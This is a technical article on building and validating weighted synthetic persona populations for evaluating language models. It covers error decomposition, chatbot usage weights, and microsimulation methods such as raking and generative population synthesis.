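# Validating persona-conditioned synthetic populations for alignment evaluation

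## Synthetic test populations and what they stand in for

A synthetic test population is a set of weighted, generated personas whose results an evaluator wants to apply to a real population. A persona is a description of a fictitious person, such as a retired nurse of 73 who lives alone in Ohio and distrusts banks. Evaluators use personas instead of recruiting people to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. They give the description to one language model, which writes a question, holds a conversation or fills in a questionnaire as that person might. They then look at how the model being tested behaves and whether it treats different kinds of people differently. Much of this work belongs to alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers and users would want, such as by refusing a dangerous request or telling a mistaken user the truth.

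Synthetic populations are attractive mostly for practical reasons. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: recruiting and scheduling people can take weeks, simulated trials can return first results within hours, and a developer can rerun the same cohort after every change to a product. These advantages have no bearing on whether the results hold for actual people. For that, the synthetic population must contain the right kinds of people in the right proportions, and the simulation must elicit roughly the same behavior from the tested model as those people would. An evaluator who meets one of these requirements perfectly but misses the other can still get a wrong result.

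### From a target population to a group summary

The evaluator first chooses a target population, the real people the evaluation's claims are about, each with a weight. Examples are "adults living in Germany" and "everyone who asked a tax chatbot a question in March, counted once per question". The evaluator then builds an attribute table with one row per persona and one column per attribute, such as age, region, schooling or first language. Finally, the evaluator turns each row into persona text, which may be a list of fields, a sentence or a page of biography.

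A language model, the simulator, reads a persona description and produces a prompt or one side of a conversation. The tested model replies, and a program, a person or another language model scores the reply on, for example, whether it refused, gave the right dosage or flattered the user. The evaluator then averages the scores within each group and combines the group averages into a total. The results won't represent women over 70 if either the persona table has hardly any of them or the simulator makes them all write like 30-year-old product managers.

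Li and colleagues ran this chain on a meal-planning chatbot. In every trial, a simulator played one persona and asked the same assistant, built on GPT-4o mini, for a multi-day meal plan to suit the persona's diet and tastes. Still in character, the simulator then stated how likely it was to follow the plan. With GPT 5.5 as the simulator, "empty nesters" were more willing than career changers, 66% against 46%. Li and colleagues tested 82 attributes this way, and no association was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also had not weighted the cohort to match any real population, so even a statistically significant difference would have described only the cohort.

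### Three roles for a persona

In the simplest role, the persona is the author of a prompt. The simulator writes one message as the described person would, the tested model answers it, and the simulation ends. The evaluator needs only a message on a subject such a person would raise, in wording they would use, with the details they would think to mention.

A persona that plays a user has to do more, because the simulator must react to what the tested model writes, often over many turns. Real users correct a chatbot, hold back context, lose patience and leave. Each of these changes what the tested model does next, so errors can build up over a conversation. Li and colleagues concede that their experiments do not directly measure disclosure, correction, refusal or abandonment, so it is unknown whether their simulated users give up when real users would.

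When the persona acts as a respondent or judge, its simulated opinion is the measurement. The evaluator asks the simulator to answer a survey as a member of a group would, or shows it two replies and asks which one that person would prefer. A mistake about what older Catholics or young programmers like therefore becomes an error in the result, whereas in the other two roles a human reader can still check what the tested model wrote and score it on the facts.

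The personas in the *PERSONA* testbed are used mostly as judges. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a repeatable way to test whether models can serve people whose values conflict. They drew attributes from the public microdata of the American Community Survey, in which each record holds a real US resident's answers. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the resulting profiles as inconsistent. The researchers then added personality traits from published distributions and had GPT-4 fill in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle, which produced 1,586 personas.

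The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between real people and language models. The authors kept 3,868 prompts that GPT-4 had classed as likely to divide opinion. GPT-4 answered each sampled question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The authors assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten version. The dataset has 200 such pairs per persona, or 317,200 in total.

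When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, which largely reflects GPT-4's agreement with itself. In a check with humans, 80 recruits each imitated one of 20 personas, four to a persona, and chose between answers. Agreement between GPT-4 and the recruits mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But the recruits were not recruited as members of the groups they imitated. The result is decent evidence that GPT-4 and ordinary people share an idea of how such a person would answer, but they could also agree because they hold the same mistaken stereotype.

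The testbed also pairs personas with questions at random. Castricato and colleagues did this so that a model trained on the data could not simply learn which topics go with which groups. That is sensible for training, but it means that an average over the dataset is not an average over the questions these people would actually ask.

MatrAIx, from August 2026, covers two of the roles on a much larger scale. In its survey environment, personas are respondents who answer questions such as whether they would still buy a six-pack of soda after a $2 price rise. In its chatbot environment, they are users who then rate the conversation. They also browse websites and operate apps in two other environments. Li and colleagues generated 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, using a scheme of 1,290 attributes, and released about a million of them.

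About 600,000 of the public million records derive from real people's data. Of these, 323,438 come from Wikipedia biographies and 113,120 from a survey of software developers, with most of the rest from Amazon reviews and a general US social survey. The authors chose the other 400,000 synthetic records to bring the whole set close to published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They call this a best-effort match to four distributions, which is fair, but a set can match all four and still draw about a third of its records from Wikipedia biographies.

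### The quantity and its two errors

Write w(g) for the share of the target population in group g, and m(g) for the tested model's mean score when real members of that group use it. The score can be a failure rate, a refusal rate, a satisfaction rating or anything else with an average. The evaluator wants to know

T = Σ w(g) · m(g)

where the sum runs over all groups. What the evaluator has are the synthetic weights v(g) and the simulated scores s(g), which give

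S = Σ v(g) · s(g)

Adding and subtracting Σ v(g) · m(g) splits the difference between the two into a pair of sums:

S − T = Σ [v(g) − w(g)] · m(g) + Σ v(g) · [s(g) − m(g)]

The first sum is the composition error and the second is the behaviour error. The composition error would remain even with a perfect simulator. Perfect weights would change the size of the behaviour error but not eliminate it.

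Take a chatbot with two groups of users and count its failures.

| | Group A | Group B | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 80% | 20% | |
| True failure rate | 10% | 30% | 14.0% |
| Synthetic weight | 90% | 10% | |
| Simulated failure rate | 12% | 18% | 12.6% |

The composition error is 10% × 10% − 10% × 30%, or −2.0 percentage points, because the synthetic population has too few of the people for whom the chatbot fails most. The behaviour error is 90% × 2% − 10% × 12%, or +0.6 points. The two errors partly cancel, leaving a total error of −1.4 points. An evaluator who saw only the total failure rates, 12.6% simulated and 14% real, might think the simulation was fairly accurate.

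The chatbot's true failure rate is 20 percentage points higher for group B than for group A, but the simulated gap is only 6 points. Reweighting the groups cannot correct this, because the gap depends only on the simulated scores. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model treats groups alike, the gap is the relevant result and the total barely matters. A simulator that produced a failure rate of 14% in both groups would match the true total exactly but show no gap.

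Correcting only one source of error can also make the estimate worse. If the simulator's two failure rates are corrected but the weights are not, the reported total drops to 12.0%, further from the truth, because the behaviour error had been offsetting part of the composition error. Correcting only the weights moves the total to 13.2%. The split between the two errors also depends partly on which weights are used to calculate the behaviour error. The formula above gives +0.6 points, whereas using the true weights gives −0.8 and leaves −0.6 for composition. The sum is the same, but two analysts could disagree about the sign of the behaviour error on identical data, so analysts should state which convention they use.

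Wrong weights do not change the total if the tested model scores the same with every group. In general, the composition error is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of weights (half the sum of their absolute differences) times the gap between the highest and lowest true group scores. In the example, the error equals this limit, which is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

The two errors also call for different evidence. An evaluator can check the weights against surveys and official statistics without using the tested model. To learn m(g), someone has to have real members of the group interact with the tested model, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. How well the two errors can be separated also depends on how the groups are defined. If the personas in "over 65" are mostly city-dwelling graduates and the real over-65s are not, the calculation will count an error of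 composition as one of behaviour.

MatrAIx shows behaviour error unusually clearly. Li and colleagues ran identical cohorts with the same weights through three different simulators on one product page, and the share of personas that chose the paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%. The simulators therefore account for the whole 70.7-point spread. Whatever share of real customers would choose the paid plan, at least one simulator must be off by more than 35 points.

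Another test measured whether simulators act as the persona text tells them to. In 400 trials, half the personas declared a habit, such as politeness, long-windedness or a liking for emoji, and the other half declared its opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 complied in 366 trials (91.5%), though it was also the only judge. GPT-5.6's rate was roughly 12 percentage points lower, and none of its 20 long-winded personas was long-winded. The failures tended to involve personas that were meant to be rude, rambling or sloppy, as plenty of real users are. Even a perfect score would show only that a simulator follows its description. Testing whether people who fit the description behave that way requires a comparison with real people.

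Behaviour error also arises when the simulator and the tested model are the same underlying model. A simulated user may then be satisfied because the answer was good or because the model favours text like its own. Li and colleagues point out that a single run is not enough to distinguish these causes, and they recommend repeating any important test with an unrelated simulator. They have not yet run the experiment that would measure the effect.

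### Whose weights: residents, users or messages

For most claims about a deployed chatbot, the target population is its users, weighted by how much they use it. For example, the claim that a chatbot gives bad medical advice in 3% of conversations doesn't cover people who never use it, because they have no conversations to count.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots. The report's appendix has separate figures for ChatGPT going back to 2023.

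| Age | Any chatbot, 2026 | ChatGPT, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 33% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 21% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 13% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 4% | 19% |
| All adults | 49% | 18% | 44% |

Dividing a group's rate of chatbot use by the overall rate gives the factor that converts its share of residents into its share of users. For use of any chatbot in 2026, the factor is about 1.35 for adults under 30 and 0.47 for those 65 and over. A synthetic population that matches the US census on age would therefore give the oldest group slightly more than twice its share of chatbot users. Use also varies by income and ethnicity. Chatbots are used by 41% of lower-income adults and 66% of upper-income adults, and by 70% of Asian adults compared with 46% to 49% of White, Black and Hispanic adults. The survey reached only English speakers among Asian adults.

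A group's share of chatbot users can still differ from its share of chatbot use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots at all, but 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily. If the population had equal numbers of men and women, women would make up about 48% of users and 43% of daily users.

Usage logs give a better estimate of the amount of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that more than 70% of use was unrelated to work. OpenAI's economists carried out the study with David Deming of Harvard. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations and that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The user base has since passed a billion.

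The population is very young when weighted by messages. In OpenAI's Signals data, as transcribed by the marketing firm Thrive Agency (2026), adults under 35 sent 66% of adult messages in March 2026, and those 65 and over sent 2.4%. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Harvard (2025) reported from the earlier study that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages, while the Signals series has 18-to-24-year-olds at 32% for July 2025. The one-year difference in the age bands looks too small to explain that gap.

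The worldwide logs and the US survey give opposite results on gender. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT usage globally. More than half of active users also write mainly in a language other than English, so an English-only synthetic population leaves out most users even if it matches them on age and gender.

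Weights also go out of date. In 2023, Pew found that American adults under 30 were about eight times as likely as those 65 and over to have used ChatGPT. By 2026 the ratio was about three, although Pew had changed the wording of its question in between. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 gained share of messages in nearly every country over the past year, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. An evaluator who still used weights from the 2023 survey would be testing for a noticeably different population from today's users.

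The right weights also depend on the task. One in ten US adults turns to chatbots for emotional support, but the share is one in five among those under 30, and women do so slightly more often than men. A test of how a model handles distress should therefore use weights that match the people who seek this support rather than the general user base.

Sometimes a test population should not be based on current users. A public agency that plans to move benefits advice to a chatbot should test for everyone entitled to benefits, including people who have never used one. Current users are also a poor guide to next year's users, since about a fifth of American non-users say they are at least somewhat likely to start within twelve months. Evaluators also have to choose between weighting by message and weighting by person. Estimating the share of replies that contain an error requires message weights,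 while estimating the share of people who ever receive one requires person weights and data on how often each person uses the system.

An evaluator can weight results by use without sampling in proportion to use. In a test of 1,000 conversations drawn by message share, about 24 would come from people aged 65 and over. If their true failure rate were 10%, the standard error would be around 6 points, which is too large for a useful group summary. The evaluator can instead simulate several hundred conversations for the group, then weight them down to the group's share of messages when computing the total.

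Few persona studies address these choices. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed papers published at leading AI and language-technology venues between 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population. Only 35% discussed in their main text whether their personas were representative, and about half mentioned no sociodemographic attribute there. A third reused an existing persona dataset unchanged, regardless of which population it was designed to represent. The reviewers searched titles and abstracts for the word "persona", so they will have missed studies that use other terms, and a paper on consistent dialogue with film characters has no real population to represent. Still, in the formula's terms, much of this literature reports an S without specifying which T it estimates.

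Batzner and colleagues distinguish representativeness from ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles real use. In 60% of the papers, the interaction was entirely constructed and unlike the way people talk to chatbots. This can cause behaviour error that no improvement in the weights would fix.

Even an evaluator who names a target population soon runs short of data on it. The data dictionary that OpenAI issued with the first version of Signals describes monthly samples of 100,000 messages from adults on consumer plans, excluding business accounts. OpenAI infers gender from first names, using only names that belong to one gender more than 95% of the time. The files give message shares by age and by gender, but not by the two together. Each such table is a margin, the distribution of one attribute alone, and it can hide differences between groups. The global split by gender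 is nearly even, but feminine names clearly lead in countries such as Brazil and Poland, while masculine names dominate in others such as Pakistan and Bangladesh. To weight women over 65 in Brazil correctly, the evaluator needs the joint distribution, the share of the population in every combination of attributes, and has to estimate it from partial tables like these.

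## How microsimulation builds a joint distribution from partial data

Estimating a joint distribution from partial tables is an old problem in microsimulation, which models a society by simulating each person or household separately and adding up the results. A transport model, for example, assigns every resident of a city a home, a job and perhaps a car, simulates a day of trips and counts the vehicles on each road. To run it, the modeller needs a list of all residents and their attributes. Census offices hold such lists but seldom release them, to protect privacy. Modellers therefore generate a synthetic population that matches the available statistics.

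In the United States, the partial data come in two forms. Public microdata contain complete individual records, but only for about 1% of people, and they locate each person only within an area of more than 100,000 residents. For a census tract, which has around 4,000 residents, the Census Bureau publishes mostly margins. In *SPEW*, Gallagher, Richardson and colleagues (2017) combined the two forms to generate synthetic US residents, and they used similar data from other countries to bring the total to over five billion synthetic people in about 70 countries.

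Neither source is enough alone. Qian, Gangwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Deep Generative Framework for Joint Households and Individuals Population Synthesis* that the microdata show how income varies with age across a whole state but not within a tract, and that the tract margins do not show this relationship at all. An evaluator who has usage logs broken down separately by age and by gender, plus a small survey that asked about both, has much the same problem.

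### Iterative proportional fitting

The standard way to combine a sample with known margins is iterative proportional fitting, which survey statisticians call raking. Deming and Stephan proposed it in *On a Least Squares Adjustment of a Sampled Frequency Table* (1940). Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* (1970) gives a fairly simple geometric proof that it converges. Beckman and colleagues introduced it to population synthesis in 1996 to generate travellers for the traffic simulation TRANSIMS.

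The method starts from a seed, which is a table counting the people in the sample with each combination of attributes. Suppose a survey of 100 people found 40 graduates and 10 non-graduates under 50, and 20 graduates and 30 non-graduates aged 50 or over. The seed then has rows (40, 10) and (20, 30). The evaluator knows from better sources that the target population has 60 people under 50 and 40 aged 50 or over, and 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates.

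The evaluator first scales the rows to their target totals. The younger row adds up to 50 but should add up to 60, so the evaluator multiplies both its cells by 1.2 to get (48, 12). The older row also adds up to 50 but should add up to 40, so multiplying it by 0.8 gives (16, 24). The columns now add up to 64 and 36 instead of 50 and 50. Multiplying the first column by 50/64 and the second by 50/36 corrects them but changes the row totals to about 54.2 and 45.8. The evaluator then repeats the row and column adjustments, and the errors in the totals shrink with each round.

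| | Under 50, degree | Under 50, no degree | 50 and over, degree | 50 and over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| First row scaling | 48 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| First column scaling | 37.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Second row scaling | 41.5 | 18.5 | 10.9 | 29.1 |
| Second column scaling | 39.6 | 19.4 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| Limit | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Independence | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

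Scaling the rows and columns does not change the odds ratio. In the seed, the odds that a younger person has a degree are 40 to 10, or 4, and the odds for an older person are 20 to 30, or two thirds. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 6. Multiplying a row by a constant leaves that row's odds unchanged, and multiplying a column changes both rows' odds by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the limit, the odds ratio is (40 × 30) / (20 × 10), which is still 6.

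The target margins contain no information about this association. They allow any number of young graduates from 10 to 50, and that number determines the other three cells. It would be 30 if age and education were independent, and it is 40 with an odds ratio of 6. The association in the fitted table therefore comes entirely from the seed, and checking only the margins can't distinguish a good seed from a bad one.

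Evaluators need the joint distribution when the tested model does unusually badly or unusually well with particular combinations of attributes, and they rarely know in advance whether it does. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time with older non-graduates and 10% of the time with everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 16% under the fitted table and 14% under independence, although both tables match every margin. If its failure rate were instead a sum of one term for age and one for education, the two overall rates would be identical, because the average of such a sum depends only on the margins.

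The procedure extends to any number of attributes by cycling through all the margins. If a published table crosses two attributes, the evaluator should use it as a target too, so that real data replaces part of the association taken from the seed. The procedure converges to the table that, of all those satisfying the targets, is closest to the seed in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If the targets contradict each other, as targets from different surveys can, the rescaling never converges.

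Raking also can't fill empty cells. Zero times any factor is zero, so a combination missing from the seed will be missing from the result, however common it is in the target population. Modellers sometimes put a tiny positive number in the empty cells, but this also admits impossible combinations, such as toddlers with degrees.

### Whole people and whole households

Raking produces fractional weights, while a traffic simulation needs whole travellers. Suppose three sampled people have weights of 2.3, 0.6 and 1.1, which add up to 4. Drawing four people at random in proportion to the weights is right on average but noisy, and it omits the first person about 3% of the time. Rounding is worse in large tables, since a thousand rare types with weights of 0.4 would all be rounded to zero.

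A widely used compromise is "truncate, replicate, sample", which the tutorial *Spatial microsimulation in R* uses. The modeller drops the decimals from each person's weight and copies the person that many times, which here gives two copies of the first person, none of the second and one of the third. The modeller then fills the one remaining place at random, with the leftover decimals of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 as the probabilities. Persona evaluations can often skip this step, because if the personas don't interact, an evaluator can run each one once and apply the fractional weight to its score.

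Households are harder because a modeller may have targets for both households and persons, and must meet them together. Giving more weight to a family with a child, for example, also gives more weight to the parents. Iterative proportional updating therefore gives each sampled household a single weight that all its members share. *Generating a synthetic population of individuals in households* (Lenormand and Deffuant, 2012) describes the algorithm. Each household has a row that records its type and how many people of each kind live in it. All weights start at 1. For each target in turn, the modeller divides the target by the current weighted total, then multiplies by that ratio the weight of every household that contributes to the total. The modeller repeats the cycle until the average relative error stops improving.

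A sample might contain three households: a lone adult, two adults, and one adult with a child. The targets are 40 one-person households, 60 two-person households, 140 adults and 20 children.

| | Lone adult | Two adults | Adult and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one cycle | 43.1 | 32.3 | 20 |
| After two cycles | 40.9 | 37.9 | 20 |
| Limit | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In the first cycle, fitting the household targets gives weights of 40, 30 and 30. These weights produce 130 adults, so fitting the adult target raises all three by about 8%, and fitting the child target then cuts the last to 20. In this example, the cycles approach a set of weights that meets all four targets. With real data, no such set may exist, and the modeller then has to accept a compromise. Lenormand and Deffuant then use the weights to draw whole households at random several times, and keep the draw that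 fits best.

They compared this with a method that needs no sample. It starts from separate lists of persons and empty households, then fills the households one member at a time using published probabilities, such as the age gap between partners. The test case was Auvergne, a French region with 1,310 municipalities and about 1.3 million inhabitants. The sample-free method fitted better, putting an average of 99.7% of households and 91.5% of individuals in the right category. But no complete real data existed, so the two researchers had used the sample-free method to generate the "true" population. This seems to have favoured that method, since the reference population followed the same household-filling rules, although they argue that leaving out one of its constraints removed any advantage. They also found, more convincingly, that the results of iterative proportional updating depended heavily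 on the quality of the initial sample.

### Swapping, sampling and learning

Combinatorial optimisation avoids fractional weights by working with whole households. The modeller picks a random set of households from the microdata, swaps one for another and keeps the swap if it brings the set closer to the targets. The search can get stuck where no single swap helps, so some modellers use simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse set to escape. Qian and colleagues mention that a genetic algorithm tried in parts of the United Kingdom performed poorly because it could not find enough people from ethnic minorities. That kind of failure would matter most to an evaluator who wants to know how a model treats minorities.

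Unlike raking and swapping, which can only reuse people in the sample, Gibbs sampling can create new ones. The modeller estimates the distribution of each attribute given all the others, such as income given age, schooling and job. Starting from any person, the program redraws one attribute at a time from these distributions, and after many rounds its output follows the joint distribution they imply. It can produce a combination that nobody in the survey had, as long as each attribute is plausible given the rest. However, the margins may drift from their targets, and Qian and colleagues note that some researchers therefore rake the output afterwards.

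Copulas help when the only good sample comes from a different region than the one being modelled. A copula describes how attributes depend on each other separately from how each is distributed. In a simple version, the modeller takes a region with good data, converts every value to its rank, so that an income becomes "higher than 80% of incomes here", and learns how the ranks are related. The modeller then converts the ranks back into values using the target region's margins. *Copula-based transferable models for synthetic population generation* (Jutras-Dubé, Al-Khasawneh and colleagues, 2023) combined this idea with machine learning and tested it on US census survey data, moving models between regions and from larger areas to smaller ones. In these transfers, the copula versions consistently had lower errors than iterative proportional fitting and produced combinations absent from the training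 sample. They still rely on the two regions having similar dependence between attributes. Ranks are also awkward for attributes with no natural order, such as religion.

Deep generative models use neural networks to learn the joint distribution from sample records. A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it, then generates synthetic people from new numbers. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model adds noise to real records step by step and learns to reverse the process. All three can handle many attributes at once, but a network trained on a state's microdata will reproduce the state's population rather than any particular neighbourhood's. Qian and colleagues addressed this for Delaware by training an autoencoder on the state's records and then fine-tuning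 it towards the margins of each census tract.

### Impossible people and missing people

If a method can invent combinations, the modeller has to check whether the invented people could exist. An empty cell in the seed can be either a structural zero or a sampling zero. A structural zero is an impossible combination, such as a six-year-old who owns a car. Lenormand and Deffuant removed these by hand, which cut 30 combinations of household size and type to 17, since a single person can't form a household of five, for example. A sampling zero is a combination that exists in the population but is missing from the sample, such as an old person living alone in a remote village.

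Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, measured the two with precision and recall:

Precision = share of generated people whose combination occurs in the real population

Recall = share of real people whose combination occurs in the generated population

Precision falls when a method generates impossible people, and recall falls when it misses real ones. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a method that generates more new combinations of traits finds more of the missing people but also produces more impossible ones.

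Calculating either requires the real population. Kim and Bansal merged South Korean household travel surveys from 2010, 2016 and 2021 into over a million records, treated these as the whole population and gave their models only a random 5%. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025) used the same design in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*. Their population has 1,066,319 people described by 13 attributes, such as age, income and usual way of getting to work. The categories allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occur in the population. The 5% sample contained 30,820 of these (11.67%), and 56.35% of the population had one of the sampled combinations.

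So any method that only reweights or copies the sample leaves out nearly 44% of this population. These people have, by definition, unusual combinations of attributes, though each attribute may be common on its own.

Tang and colleagues' diffusion model, trained on the sample alone, reached a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 81.1%. They compared this with Kim and Bansal's published results for several versions of two older kinds of model. The autoencoders had recall of 80% to 82% and precision of 74% to 79%, and the adversarial networks had recall of 74% to 81% and precision of 80% to 89%. The diffusion model has the best balance of recall and precision, but only by a small margin, and the adversarial networks can be tuned to generate fewer impossible people.

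The measured precision probably understates how many of the generated people could exist. The million records average only about four people per combination and are a sample from a country of some 50 million. A generated person who matches no record counts as an error, even though someone like that may well live in South Korea and not have taken the travel survey. Even a second survey of a million real Koreans would score below 100% on both measures.

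Recall has a different weakness, because one generated person is enough to cover a combination shared by thousands. In *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026) therefore added measures that account for the number of people in each combination. They trained adversarial networks on 1% of a Montreal survey of 162,588 people with seven attributes. That sample held 628 of the 4,282 combinations, covering 78.2% of the people. The best network for recovering the missing combinations generated 70.6% of them. The figure fell to 57.9% when generated people counted only up to the real number in each combination.

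Over all combinations, the best count-aware score was 69.0%. For populations of equal size, this score is one minus the total variation distance, so the synthetic weights were still 0.31 away from the real ones. A method can therefore find most of the missing people and still weight them rather poorly. If a tested model's failure rates span 20 points across these combinations, the earlier limit on composition error means its overall failure rate could be misestimated by up to about 6 points. The actual error would usually be smaller, because reaching the limit requires all the excess weight to fall on combinations with the highest failure rate and all the missing weight on those with the lowest, or the reverse.

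### A language model as the synthesiser

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which attributes go together, so they might fill the gaps in a small sample with fewer impossible people. Lim, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, tested this on the same Korean surveys. They prompted GPT-4o with a few example records to generate more. They also fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2, with 82 million parameters, on the 5% sample written out as sentences. They trained one version with the attributes in random order and another with an order derived from a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, so that a person's schooling came before age and occupation. Each method generated about a million people.

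| Method | Recall | Precision | Error in margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the sample | 56.4% | 100.0% | 0.008 |
| Autoencoder | 81.5% | 73.6% | 0.037 |
| Adversarial network | 80.8% | 81.4% | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 50.2% | 84.6% | 0.220 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, random order | 80.3% | 90.8% | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, network order | 76.0% | 95.3% | 0.249 |

GPT-4o covered fewer real people than copying the sample would have, and about 15% of the people it generated had combinations of attributes that never occur in the data. Its million records contained only 40,666 distinct combinations, which Lim and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to return to the most typical ones. Most persona sets come from similar prompting, often without any real records as examples. GPT-4o is now an old model and a newer one might do better, but confirming that would require counting the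 combinations it produces.

The fine-tuned models did much better on feasibility, with a precision of about 95% for the network order, and kept most of the recall. GPT-2 versions of different sizes, up to 774 million parameters, scored about the same. The models reproduced the margins less accurately than the adversarial network did, with an average error, relative to each category's true share, five to eight times as large. Lim and colleagues suggest that the models generate coherent individuals at the expense of exact proportions. In an evaluation, wrong proportions are composition error, even if each persona is plausible. Raking the output to known margins would be an obvious fix, but they did not test it.

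The copied sample's tiny error in the margins is also lower than an evaluator of chatbot users should usually expect, because the sample was drawn at random from the population it had to match. Such evaluators rarely have a random sample of their target population.

### Which assumptions persona sets inherit

The most important assumption is that the seed has the same odds ratios as the target population, which is hard to satisfy for chatbot users. Suppose an evaluator rakes census microdata to the known age and education of users. The number of users in each cell is the number of residents times their rate of use, so the result is correct only if that rate is a factor for age multiplied by a factor for education. If the chatbot is used by 60% of young graduates, 40% of young non-graduates, 30% of older graduates and 20% of older non-graduates, the condition holds and the odds ratio among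 users is 6, as in the seed. If the rates for older graduates and non-graduates are 40% and 10% instead, the true odds ratio among users is 2.25, but raking would still return 6. The Pew rates quoted earlier describe use by one attribute at a time, so they can't show which case applies.

Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, compared raking with three other ways to adjust a sample to a different population: maximum likelihood, minimum chi-squared and least squares. But no estimator can recover an association that neither the sample nor the targets contain. A small survey of actual users that records age and education together would help more than refining the fitting further.

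The problem is worse if a language model generated the seed. Suppose the model exaggerated the link between youth and education in the earlier example, giving its personas an odds ratio of 20 instead of 6. Raking them to the correct margins gives rows of about (44.8, 15.2) and (5.2, 34.8). Every margin is now right, but the set has only about half as many older graduates as the target population. Researchers who rake such personas and report a perfect match with the census have corrected only the margins. The next stage, an audit of the finished set against official statistics, therefore also needs crossed tables.

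Microsimulation also keeps real combinations of attributes, which persona sets often lose. When a modeller copies a surveyed person's record, the copy includes the attributes that no target covers, in the combination that person had. Castricato and colleagues started from such records, but GPT-4 then wrote the open-ended parts of their personas. GPT-4 therefore determined the association between those parts and age or income, and reweighting by census attributes does not change that association within each cell.

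The joint distribution becomes harder to estimate as attributes are added. With seven attributes, a 1% sample covered 78% of the people in Montreal, but with 13, a 5% sample covered only 56% of the people in the Korean surveys. Thirty attributes with two values each would allow over a billion combinations, and the MatrAIx scheme has far more than 30 attributes. Nobody can estimate a joint distribution of that size from surveys. An evaluator has to choose a handful of attributes that are likely to change how the tested model performs, get their joint distribution roughly right, and treat the others as decorative detail or as an explicit assumption.

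Household fitting matters less for personas, unless the evaluation concerns families or the persona text describes who lives in the home. A set of personas fitted only to person-level margins can have the right numbers of married women and married men but still describe marriages that don't match.

Filters for impossible people can also be applied to persona sets, but a language model prompted to reject inconsistent personas, as GPT-4 was for the *PERSONA* testbed, filters by plausibility. It may remove a six-year-old car owner, but it may also remove a 19-year-old widow or a farm labourer with a doctorate, and such people do exist, though they are rare. An evaluator who uses such a filter should therefore check a sample of the rejected personas against microdata. Each rejection also changes the weights, so the evaluator should rake the set again afterwards.

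## Checking persona attributes against official statistics

An evaluator can check a finished attribute table in two ways. Internal validation compares the synthetic population with the data used to build it, such as the age margin that served as a target for raking. External validation compares it with data that had no part in building it. According to *Model checking and evaluation*, a chapter of the tutorial *Spatial microsimulation in R*, internal validation is the "bare minimum" for any model, and researchers mislead readers if they present it as validating their results.

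Internal validation finds faults in the fitting, such as a mistake in the code or a sample that lacks a kind of person the targets require. It also finds targets that count different populations, such as age and employment tables that add up to different totals. It can't detect a bad seed. In the earlier example of age and education, the raked table and the independent one would both pass.

External validation tests the source data as well as the fitting, so a failure is harder to trace. Modellers do it less often, mainly because they have usually already put the best available data into the model. An evaluator can keep some data for this check by leaving a table out of the fitting. For example, they could rake a persona set to age, sex and region, then compare it with official figures on education by age, which the raking never used. If the two agree, the seed probably has about the right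 association between education and age.

Independent data also contain errors. In *Detecting synthetic population bias using a spatially-oriented framework and independent validation data*, Embury, Nara and colleagues (2024) generated two synthetic populations of San Diego County and compared them with counts of mobile phones at particular places. This comparison showed errors in much the same areas as a comparison with the official commuting data used in the model. But phone data contain too few older people and too many people with high incomes, so a mismatch may come from errors in either the synthetic population or the phone data.

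### What the measures of fit can miss

Suppose the fitted table from the earlier example is the real population of 100: 40 younger graduates, 20 younger non-graduates, 10 older graduates and 30 older non-graduates. A persona set built as if age and education were independent has 30, 30, 20 and 20 in the same groups, so every cell is off by 10 people.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value here |
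|---|---|---|
| Total absolute error | Add up the absolute differences in counts | 40 people |
| Standardised absolute error | Divide the total absolute error by the population | 0.40 |
| Total variation distance | Halve the sum of the absolute differences in shares | 0.20 |
| Standardised root mean squared error | Take the square root of the mean squared difference in shares, then divide by the mean share | 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 |

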